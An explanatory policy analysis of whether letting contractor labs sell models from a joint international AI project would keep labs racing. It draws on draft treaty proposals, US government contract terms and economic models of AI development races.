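# Would letting contractor AI labs sell models derived from a joint project sustain racing?

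## What would a contractor lab be allowed to sell?

A joint AI project is a publicly funded effort by several governments to develop frontier AI (the most capable AI of its day) under shared control. No such project exists as of December 2026. Private companies train the leading models and sell access to them. Proponents of a joint project mostly worry that competition between companies or states leaves too little time for safety work, and they want governments to run the riskiest training in one place.

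Governments that wanted to run a joint project would need the people and know-how that AI companies already have. They could absorb the companies, by buying or seizing them and making their staff public employees, or they could hire the companies as contractors. A contractor lab does development work for the project but remains a separate company, with its own shareholders and its own plans for after the contract ends. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers absorption very unlikely in the United States because buying the labs at market price would cost trillions of dollars and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition.

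Hiring labs as contractors leaves a problem that absorbing them into the project would probably remove. Labs today race each other, meaning that they develop capabilities faster than they would under a rule binding all of them, because each fears losing its position to a rival. (A lab that would go just as fast with its competitors held back isn't racing in this sense.) Among other things, each lab fears losing the commercial prize, the extra value that goes to whichever lab ends up leading the market. If contractors are allowed to sell models derived from the project, some of that prize may survive inside an institution that governments set up partly to eliminate it. If they aren't, the project has less to offer them.

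### Owning a model and selling it

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. The model's owner decides who may copy it and on what terms. A company can sell access to a model it doesn't own if it has permission and a running copy. Amazon's cloud business, for example, sells access to the Claude models, which Anthropic owns. An owner may also be unable to sell its own model, because it has signed away the right or because a regulator forbids the sale.

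Commercial rights, meaning permission for a contractor lab to sell products or access based on project-derived models, are separate from ownership of those models. "Project-derived" has to cover any model the project trains, and also any model that a lab builds from the project's weights, data, methods or findings. If a lab's engineers learn a new training method on the project and use it at their own lab to train a fresh model for sale, the lab has copied no file, but it is still selling something that public money paid for. A contract can fairly easily keep weights in one building, but it is harder to control the use of methods that people remember, so any rule on commercial rights will be weaker for methods.

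"Selling" a model can also mean two things. A company can sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. Or it can sell the weights, which lets the buyer run and alter the model.

The possible arrangements, from loosest to strictest, look roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who may sell it | What a contractor can still compete for |
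|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor owns and sells | Contractor | Contractor | The market, with a model that no rival has |
| One licensed contractor | Project | One contractor | The licence, and then the market |
| Several licensed contractors | Project | Several contractors | Customers for much the same model |
| Project alone sells | Project | Project | Fees and the next contract |
| Nobody sells | Project | Nobody | Fees and the next contract |

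The rows are ordered by how much control the project keeps, not by how hard the labs would race. A single exclusive licence gives the project more control than leaving each contractor its own model, but it could make the labs compete harder because only one of them can win it. Real licences would also fit the rows less neatly, since a licence can be limited to one country, industry or year, and a project can keep the developer separate from the sellers.

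Every row of the table covers only models derived from the project. Even where nobody sells those models, the government members would still use them. A contractor could also keep selling models it had trained elsewhere with its own money, unless another rule limited outside frontier training (the training of the most capable models outside the project by anyone, including contractors).

### Two proposals for a joint project

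The most concrete text on this question is a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill, in the appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The draft defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a commercial venture between governments is a closer model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. MacAskill presents the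 plan as unfinished and expects its specifics to be wrong.

The organisation's nine founding countries would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The organisation would hire one or more companies to do the development (the note's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Under the draft, the organisation would own the intellectual property in the work, including the resulting models, so a contractor would initially have nothing from the project to sell.

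At least at first, the organisation itself sells access to the models. Non-member countries may buy API access to the models it chooses to open up, provided they keep to its limits on training and don't attack members. Members receive profits in proportion to their investment, and a fraction goes to these cooperating non-members. Very large companies may also invest for a share of the profits, but they get no votes. A contractor lab that qualified as an investor could therefore earn money from the models without holding commercial rights in them.

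But the starting position can change. The draft's list of "major decisions" includes whether to transfer intellectual property rights, along with the ability to commercialise, to "a private company or companies". That wording would allow one exclusive seller or several. It would also allow the loosest arrangement in the table, because the organisation could transfer the property itself. Deploying a model and releasing its weights are separate items on the same list, so a company could win the rights to a model and then have to wait for another vote before it could sell anything.

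Granting a lab commercial rights would be a major decision, which needs two thirds of the vote, and votes follow equity. The United States holds 52 percent, the other eight founders hold 15 percent between them, the draft reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23 percent. If the threshold is two thirds of all equity, the United States cannot grant the rights alone, but it can do so narrowly with the support of every other founder, at 67 percent. Companies can also buy equity, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 parts in 77, or 67.5 percent, and could grant the rights to an American lab over everyone else's objection.

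The draft treaty does not specify which way to count. The body of MacAskill's note adds a second safeguard, agreement from two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the treaty text omits it. For a decision worth this much to American companies, the second safeguard looks like the one that would constrain the outcome, and a real treaty would need to include it if the other members wanted a say.

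The draft also limits training outside the project. Members agree to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training) only if the organisation approves the run and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research and development. That threshold is fifty times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Belfield estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The organisation can change the threshold as it learns more. Since countries make this commitment, each would presumably have to bind its own labs to it by law.

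The treaty text is looser than the note's summary, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project. The text allows large training runs with permission, so a contractor lab could do the project's work, hold no rights in the results, and still train and sell a large model of its own, as long as that model was not very useful for automating AI research.

Legal ownership also means little if someone else has the only working copy. MacAskill therefore proposes that the project encrypt the weights, if the technology allows, and give each founding member a part, so that decryption requires the consent of two thirds of the founders. A contractor with commercial rights would also need that consent, or would have to serve its customers from inside the project's data centres.

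Belfield's plan, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", draws on a different precedent, the F-35 fighter program. Lockheed Martin leads that program for the United States, and allied countries share the costs and subcontracts. The partnership would buy the newest chips, build a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it with leading labs. Belfield wants the companies to profit and considers this the most likely way to make them willing partners.

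Belfield gives two options for who sells access to the model. In the first (the fourth row of the table), the partnership runs the model centrally and provides API access to users in all the participating countries. In the second (the third row), the partnership securely transfers the weights to licensed entities in each country, which may be private corporations or public agencies, and these adapt the model and sell access domestically. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. As with the power stations, the licensees would need to be monitored, and a new International AI Agency would do this to make sure nobody copies the model or fine-tunes it (trains it further) into something dangerous. Belfield specifies who may provide access but not who would own the model, which could matter a good deal if a licensee, or a lab that had helped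 with the training, wanted to build a successor.

The two plans differ more sharply over who decides. MacAskill would have a supermajority decide commercial rights. Belfield expects the US government to be the primary decision-maker, with allies and companies notified or consulted and free to leave. The plans also restrain outside training differently. Belfield would give the partnership the newest chips first, and perhaps in time exclusively, rather than ban private frontier runs. Private developers would then either join or work at a smaller scale, building on other people's models.

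### What labs' US government contracts say

No contract exists for either plan. The closest examples are the agreements American labs already sign with the US government, which start from the opposite default to MacAskill's draft.

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a small business or nonprofit that makes an invention with federal research money may usually keep title to it, and the government gets a licence to use it. A presidential memorandum of 1983 extended much the same treatment to larger companies. An agency must justify any departure from this rule. In defence contracts, the contractor also generally keeps ownership of software and technical data, and the breadth of the government's licence depends largely on who paid for the work. *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*, a law firm's summary of the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property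 Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), lists levels that include unlimited rights, which let the government do practically anything with the material; government purpose rights, which limit it to government purposes; and restricted rights, which allow only narrow use.

In these negotiations, the Pentagon usually fights for its own freedom of use. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes a department that wants licences broad enough to maintain and upgrade an AI system with or without the original developer, because earlier weapons programs left it dependent on single suppliers. Such licences would not stop the developer from selling a civilian version, and neither do the default terms. If an American agency hired a lab to build a frontier model and wrote no special terms, the top row of the table would probably apply. A treaty organisation would write its own contracts and could choose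 different terms, but it would be negotiating with companies used to keeping title.

The best-known current agreements date from July 2025, when the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The agreements are "other transactions", which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and leave the two sides to bargain over intellectual property. A lawsuit led to the release of more than 400 pages of the paperwork in September 2026. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes companies building prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and says all four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. Biddle reports no terms on who owns the results,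 and many of the documents are heavily redacted.

A version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon lists among the deliverables the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this text was a draft and that the final contract has no such phrase. The contract of February 27, 2026 still has the heading about Mission Models, but the passage below it is entirely blacked out. So the government seems to be paying for work on a special line of models, and the public record doesn't show who owns them or whether OpenAI may reuse the work elsewhere. Who holds the models may matter more than who owns them. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government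 Contracts?*, points out that OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only from the cloud and keeps control of the safety systems around them, which may constrain the customer more than written restrictions would.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, has proposed a clause with much plainer ownership terms for contracts where a language model processes government data. On Jenner & Block's reading in *AI for GSA Contractors*, an early draft from March 2026 would have given the government any model a company fine-tuned under the contract and left the company only the base model. The June revision keeps the government's ownership of its data and of "custom developments". *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the revision also bars contractors from training on government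 data, using it to improve models for other customers, or selling it.

In return, the companies got a limit on government use of their systems. The March draft would have allowed use for "any lawful Government purpose", but the June version allows only the purposes of the particular contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version also confirms that contractors need not disclose model weights. The clause was still a proposal in late August, when *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported more than 75 comments, including a request from Palantir that the agency withdraw the rule.

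None of these contracts creates a joint project. In each, one government buys from companies that compete with each other and keep selling their main models to everyone else. The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's program for AI in science, isn't a joint project either, because it is a national effort, though it works with private labs.

The GSA's split between base model and custom work would also be hard to apply to a joint project. It suits a buyer who takes a finished commercial model and has it adapted. A joint project would pay for the base model itself, which the clause leaves with the contractor, so its negotiators would have to settle who owns that model and who may sell it, with little precedent from the AI industry. The ban on reusing government data is a more promising starting point, because it already restricts what a lab builds for its other customers. But it covers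 only data, so a joint project that also wanted to reserve its training methods and research findings would need a broader clause and a way to check whether a lab had complied.

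## How much of the race between labs comes from the commercial prize?

The right to sell project-derived models matters for racing only if the prospect of sales is a large part of why labs hurry. A founder may also believe the technology is safer in their own lab's hands, or may want the prestige of being first, and neither motive would disappear if a treaty organisation refused a sales licence. Nobody has measured how much each motive contributes. The evidence consists of a handful of economic models and some figures on how labs use their chips. The models are fairly good at explaining how a prize speeds up a race, but much weaker at estimating by how much.

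The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The paper's name for e is "enmity", but e is just how much more a team values its own success than another team's.

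Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let s be the share of possible precautions a team takes, e how much more it values winning safely than a rival winning safely, and μ how much capability matters relative to precautions. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n with n teams. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes a third of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is two thirds. If e falls to one half, the chance of disaster falls to one third.

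Commercial rights would enter this model through e, its enmity term. A lab that loses the market but still receives half the profits loses less than a lab that receives nothing. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. But e also covers plain hostility between teams, and the model leaves out time. Teams compete only by skimping on safety, so the model can't show how much sooner the AI arrives because of the prize.

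### What a month of delay has to buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how quickly N labs get through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent and lets each lab choose one constant share for capability research. The total stock of compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Research has diminishing returns, so a lab that cuts its capability research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

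Delay can reduce danger because safety knowledge builds up over time. A slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to handle it, though it also spends longer at that level. In the baseline the first effect wins. Gan calls the net saving V, the value of a month: the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. (Cumulative hazard H is the monthly risk added up over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where this e is the usual mathematical constant.)

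A catastrophe at any one of the N labs destroys the stakes of all of them, and each lab's work produces 1/N of the total hazard. The hazard falls by V if every lab takes an extra month, but only by V/N if a single lab does.

They also compete for a prize. A lab that finishes at date T_n wins it with probability

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / [e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N)]

Economists call this a logit contest. The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much a head start counts. At κ = 0 the winner is random regardless of speed, and at a very high κ the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan's figure for κ is 7.5 percent a month, so a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 55 percent of the time, so a lab that fell a year behind would still have a fair chance of winning.

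Every lab that survives ends up with a business worth B, and the winner gets a further Π. The prize share π is the prize as a fraction of the labs' total worth: π = Π/(Π + NB). In the baseline π is 0.50, so with three labs the prize is worth as much as all three ordinary businesses combined. Labs discount future payoffs at a monthly rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent, or 3 percent a year.

Now take a lab that is considering one month of delay. It loses r because its payoff comes later. It also loses κ(N−1)π/N, which is what the winning odds that pass to its rivals were worth. In return, the danger falls by V/N. The lab accepts the delay only if the reduction in danger is at least as large as the two losses together, and multiplying through by N gives Gan's hurdle:

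V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

The threshold is much lower for a common rule that delays every lab by a month. No lab's odds of winning change and the danger falls by the full V, so the labs as a group should accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

For three labs, the first term is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent. With a prize share of 0.50, the second term is 7.5 × 2 × 0.50, or 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. With a prize share of 0.25, the second term halves and the hurdle falls to 4.5 percent. With no contest, the hurdle is 0.75 percent. A higher hurdle means faster research, because in the baseline V is larger for labs already going fast.

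| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, prize share 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs, same Π and B | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize share 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

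With two labs, the prize share rises to 0.60 because there is one fewer ordinary business to weigh against the prize. The hurdle still falls, since each lab can take odds from only one rival. Adding a fourth lab raises research to 95 percent of compute, the model's limit, and raises the risk to 81 percent.

The research shares at the bottom of the table look implausibly small, partly because the stock of compute grows so much. After four years it is 256 times larger, so a third of a percent of it is over four fifths of what the lab started with. The shares are also small because, in the model, a lab earns no money before the finish line.

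### Putting commercial rights into the formula

Gan doesn't discuss licences or joint projects, so the analysis below, which applies the formula to arrangements a joint project might choose, goes beyond what Gan tests.

Giving the exclusive right to sell to whichever contractor finishes first would leave the race in place and could easily make it worse. In an open market, a lab that finishes second can still win customers back, but a contractor that misses an exclusive licence can't, so κ would probably be higher. In Gan's model, doubling κ pushes research to the 95 percent limit.

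Pooling profits lowers the prize share, π. If the labs agree in advance to split a fraction f of the prize equally, the prize shrinks to (1−f)Π and the pooled money is added to the value of the labs' ordinary businesses. The industry's total value doesn't change, so the prize share becomes exactly (1−f)π. Pooling half the prize would move a three-lab race from the first row of the table to the third, at least in theory.

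Giving every contractor the same model on the same day would mainly lower κ, because finishing early would no longer give a lab a head start in the market. The hurdle depends on κ and π only through their product, so halving either one has the same effect. κ seems unlikely to reach zero, because the lab that built most of a model would know best how to turn it into products.

Sharing the research would go further than sharing the finished model. Gan works through an ideal version of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so all the labs work from a single frontier. A lab that does more research then brings everyone's finish forward equally. Its odds of the prize stay at 1/N, and it faces all the hazard its research adds, in the same proportion as the time it saves. Both extra terms drop out of the hurdle, leaving r, just as under a common rule. A joint project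 in which contractors pooled all their findings would come fairly close to this without needing every lab in the world to publish. Gan notes that real releases fall short of the ideal because findings come out late, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what a lab publishes. Private work looks like the serious problem for a contractor that also runs its own lab.

Hiring only one developer sets N to 1 and reduces the hurdle to r only if the other labs stop. When one of three labs in the model slows to the common-rule pace by itself, the other two slow from 50 percent research to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that would result if all three labs had to keep to the same pace.

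If nobody may sell the project's models, those models carry no commercial prize. The labs would still compete over any models they trained elsewhere, and the prize in the formula need not come from customers. A very large follow-on contract, promised to the contractor that made the fastest progress, would have the same effect as an exclusive licence.

A project might prefer to keep the commercial prize and require more safety work. Gan tests something similar by raising the share of compute that every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, to see what safety audits like those in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could achieve. The labs respond by putting more compute into capability research, up to the remaining 75 percent, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety share lowers the risk to 4 percent.

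If the governments in charge of a joint project set its pace themselves, the hurdle would measure how much each contractor stood to gain from evading the rule, rather than determine the project's speed. At the common-rule pace, a contractor that secretly gained a month would add about 2.75 percent to its expected payoff and lose about 0.08 percent to the extra danger. With no contest, it would gain 0.25 percent and lose the same 0.08 percent. By this arithmetic, the prize makes the net gain from cheating roughly sixteen times as large, which is a reason to care about commercial rights even when governments firmly control the project's speed.

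### How far to trust the numbers

The size of the contest in Gan's model is an assumption, as Gan acknowledges. Gan supposes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and works out how high the hurdle must be to produce that. Discounting and shared hazard explain 0.75 percent of it, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The contest therefore makes up 94 percent of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common-rule hurdle, largely because of how the calculation is set up.

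The leftover would include any other reason for wanting to be first, such as a founder's wish to keep AI out of worse hands. Suppose half of it has nothing to do with money. Removing the commercial half would leave a hurdle of 4.5 percent and a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with a 12 percent chance if the whole contest were removed. The model therefore can't really settle whether sales are the main motive, but it does show how much would follow if they were.

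The labs themselves provide some evidence of their motives, though it is thin. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a commentator's close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down alone. This fits a commercial contest well, but a prospectus is about business risks, so we would expect it to contain business reasons whatever else drove the company.

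The share of the risk that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on whether the contest is removed first. Removing it first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the 6 percent risk under the common rule. If each lab is instead first made to count all the hazard from its own work, the contest term is divided by three, the hurdle drops to 2.75 percent, and the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. No split between the two forces is uniquely right because they multiply each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will chase any prize harder. The 91 percent figure is the relevant one for a project that changed only the sales rights and left the labs otherwise as they were. For a project that had already made contractors answer for the hazard, through liability for example,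 39 percent is closer.

Both figures assume that full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it goes first and 20 percent if it goes second. Below about 12 percent, the contest accounts for none of the gap, because discounting and shared hazard are enough to push labs past half of their compute even without a prize.

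Surveys that Gan cites put the median AI researcher's estimate of the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff. That's a fair point about the true risk, but labs act on the risk they believe in, and the model assumes their estimates are correct. A lab whose leaders privately put the risk at 10 percent would race even without a commercial prize, so refusing it a licence wouldn't slow it much.

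If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50 percent research a stable choice. With κ held at 7.5 percent, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff go to the limit. But the contest's share of the risk gap hardly changes with takeoff length, so the hazard level is the more important uncertainty for this question.

Of the model's omissions, sales revenue bears most directly on commercial rights. The labs in the model receive their entire payoff at the end, with no revenue from customers and no chips bought with it. Real labs earn money from each AI model they release, which gives them a reason to release the next one sooner and helps pay for the compute to train it. Leaving revenue out therefore probably understates how much sales rights speed up the race. But serving customers also uses chips, which has the opposite effect.

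### Customers and research compete for the same chips

Labs that sell access to their models use some of their compute to serve customers, which leaves less for training new models. If a joint project barred its contractors from selling, they could move that compute into capability research, and the ban might speed up the work it was meant to slow.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, and that R&D's share was larger in 2024. Anthropic leans further towards research. According to company accounts examined in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), serving paying customers took no more than 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and no more than 27 percent between January and June 2026. The rest covers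 free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026) puts the company's total compute spending for those six months at $8.9 billion.

Chips are also scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens (the units of text that models process) is growing much faster than the supply of compute to serve it. So a lab that takes on more customers today probably gives up some research.

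A sales ban could speed research up by freeing the chips that serve customers. In the first of Gan's models, a lab that moved all of those chips into capability research would raise research's share of its chips from 50 to 95 percent and finish in 14.6 months instead of 18. That speedup matters, but it is small compared with the 11 months that halving the prize adds. The lab would also have little reason to move the chips if the ban had removed most of the prize. The worry is strongest for a partial ban, where contractors can't sell the project's models but are still racing to sell something else.

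The share of compute that goes to customers can also mislead, because customers help pay for the total. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025. Gan reports that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D in 2024. Even if that share then fell to half, R&D compute still grew nearly threefold. OpenAI might have raised the money for that growth without customers, but investors presumably put in money because they expected it to have them.

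Compute used to serve customers can also be a reserve for safety work. In the companion paper on where a lab should find extra compute for safety research, Gan finds that moving about ten percentage points of compute from customers to safety lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent without delaying any new capability. Using more of it early lowers the risk to about 51 percent. A lab without customers would have to take the same compute from capability research, which would slow it down. Slowing down is arguably the goal, and Gan finds that capability research becomes the better source anyway once it takes more than about 64 percent of compute. But a lab in a race would resist cutting research much more than it would resist serving fewer customers.

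In MacAskill's plan, the joint project would itself sell access to its models, so its members would face this trade-off within the project when deciding how many of their chips to use to earn money.

### Do other models agree?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Safety improves at a steady speed g, where the top development speed is 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety. Each firm can see what the other is doing and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment.

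The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two thresholds. Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and the two firms can't settle into permanent restraint. Above (1−g)α, "pacing", in which a leading firm waits for both safety and its rival to catch up, is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between the thresholds, both are possible. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0, and the risk of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would be better off if both held back, but a firm that slows down while the other keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced too.

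Racing, meaning going faster than a common rule would allow, occurs in that middle band. In the low-risk region, both firms earn more if both go at full speed than if both hold back, so a rule designed to maximize their profits would allow full speed. The middle band has width (1−g)β and exists only because one firm's progress reduces the other's profits, which supports Gan's emphasis on labs taking business from each other.

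Sharing access by licensing a model to many contingent sellers who don't hurt each other could end racing but still leave every firm wanting to hurry. If β falls while α stays the same, the lower threshold rises and the band narrows, so some pairs of firms that wanted to slow down but couldn't would now prefer full speed. Governments might want to go slower than either firm does, because the firms' profits leave out most of what the public would lose in a disaster.

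An older and a newer study reach different conclusions about whether competitors should see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Contractors working side by side for years could also respond to each other, so openness inside the project would probably make restraint easier.

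*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) puts more weight on the number of firms than on the size of the prize. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm still needs something to win, but because it is already racing at an expected loss, reducing its prize may do less than removing some of its competitors.

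They are also more hopeful than Gan about one firm slowing down first. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to a slower pace should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. Rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N−2) and speed up if it is smaller. In the three-lab baseline the two are equal, so a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change the others' pace.

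The most encouraging result for a joint project from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is that a public developer that puts safety ahead of speed can make its private competitors more cautious. This effect depends on the public developer actually being cautious. If the project's own contractors were competing for an exclusive right to sell, outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the project from another entrant in the race.

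## Would contractor labs still have rivals to race against?

Economic models of racing take it for granted that labs have competitors. A joint project would change who competes with whom, and in principle it could leave a contractor with nobody to race. The argument that sales rights would keep the race going anyway has four premises:

1. Contractors keep doing frontier research of their own, outside the project.
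2. Selling project-derived models pays for that research.
3. A lab that reaches a new capability first wins customers by it.
4. No rule forbids outside frontier training.

If all four are true, a contractor sells the project's models, spends the money on its own next model, and hurries because a rival is doing the same. The race would then continue roughly as it does today, with public money added.

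The claim that sales income sustains racing matters least. Such income helps labs race, but investors who expect customers later can also pay for research. Letting contractors sell project-derived models only if they spent none of the profit on frontier research wouldn't help much either, because they would use the profit for salaries and rent and spend the money this freed up on chips. Without income from the project's models, labs would still race, but on smaller budgets.

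Giving every contractor the same project model on the same day would remove most of the advantage of releasing it first. But a contractor could still win customers by releasing its own models before anyone else had an equivalent.

A contract could require contractors to move all their frontier research into the project, where governments set the pace. Contractors would still sell models, but they would have no private frontier programs for those sales to support. However, the contract would bind only the labs that sign it.

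A law against frontier training outside the joint project would bind every lab in the country, but the United States has no such law. It does have the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing the problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns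 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan points out that it also has no penalties, and that even if its four layers of control became law, each lab could still choose its own pace. In Gan's model, labs develop faster when safety research improves, just as they do when the safety budget grows. As a result, making that research 25 percent more productive lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 66 percent.

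### What a ban on outside frontier training would do

If the governments in a joint project outlawed frontier training anywhere else and could enforce the ban, the domestic race to the frontier would end even if contractors kept selling models. Contractors could still adapt the project's models for hospitals or banks and compete freely for customers, including on price. But even a lab that won every customer couldn't use the money to train a more capable model than the project's, because frontier training would be legal only inside the project, at the project's pace.

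Hadshar and Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mentions a design close to this. The central project would do only pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and safety testing. It would have to share models close to the state of the art with several private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. Hadshar and Davidson want these sales in order to limit the project's power. If the companies had no frontier training runs of their own, they would also have little to race for at the frontier.

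Some competition in capabilities would survive. The draft treaty's threshold of 10^27 FLOP would leave labs free to get as much as they could out of training runs just below it. A contractor with a copy of the project's weights could do better by starting from a frontier model and adding to it with far less compute than the threshold. A ban that counted only the compute in each new run would allow this, so the ban would also have to cover further training of the project's models, at least where that training added general capabilities rather than, say, knowledge of a hospital's record system.

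Evasion is the bigger problem. Gan doesn't model a ban, but the model's equations allow a rough estimate of the effect of cheating. Suppose three labs keep to the common rule, under which the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and one of them secretly puts 1.5 percent of its compute into capability research. If the hidden compute doubles every six months, like everyone else's, the cheating lab finishes in about 42 months and wins the commercial prize almost four times in five. If the hidden compute can't grow, the lab needs about 15 years and gains nothing by cheating. So controlling the supply of new chips seems to matter much more than finding every existing one.

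A ban on outside training would be easier to enforce against commercial cheating, because a lab has to show its product to sell it. Regulators could ask any seller for records of how it trained a model, and a lab that had trained one illegally would have to forge them. A lab using the model for its own research, or a government using it for its army, would not have to show it to anyone.

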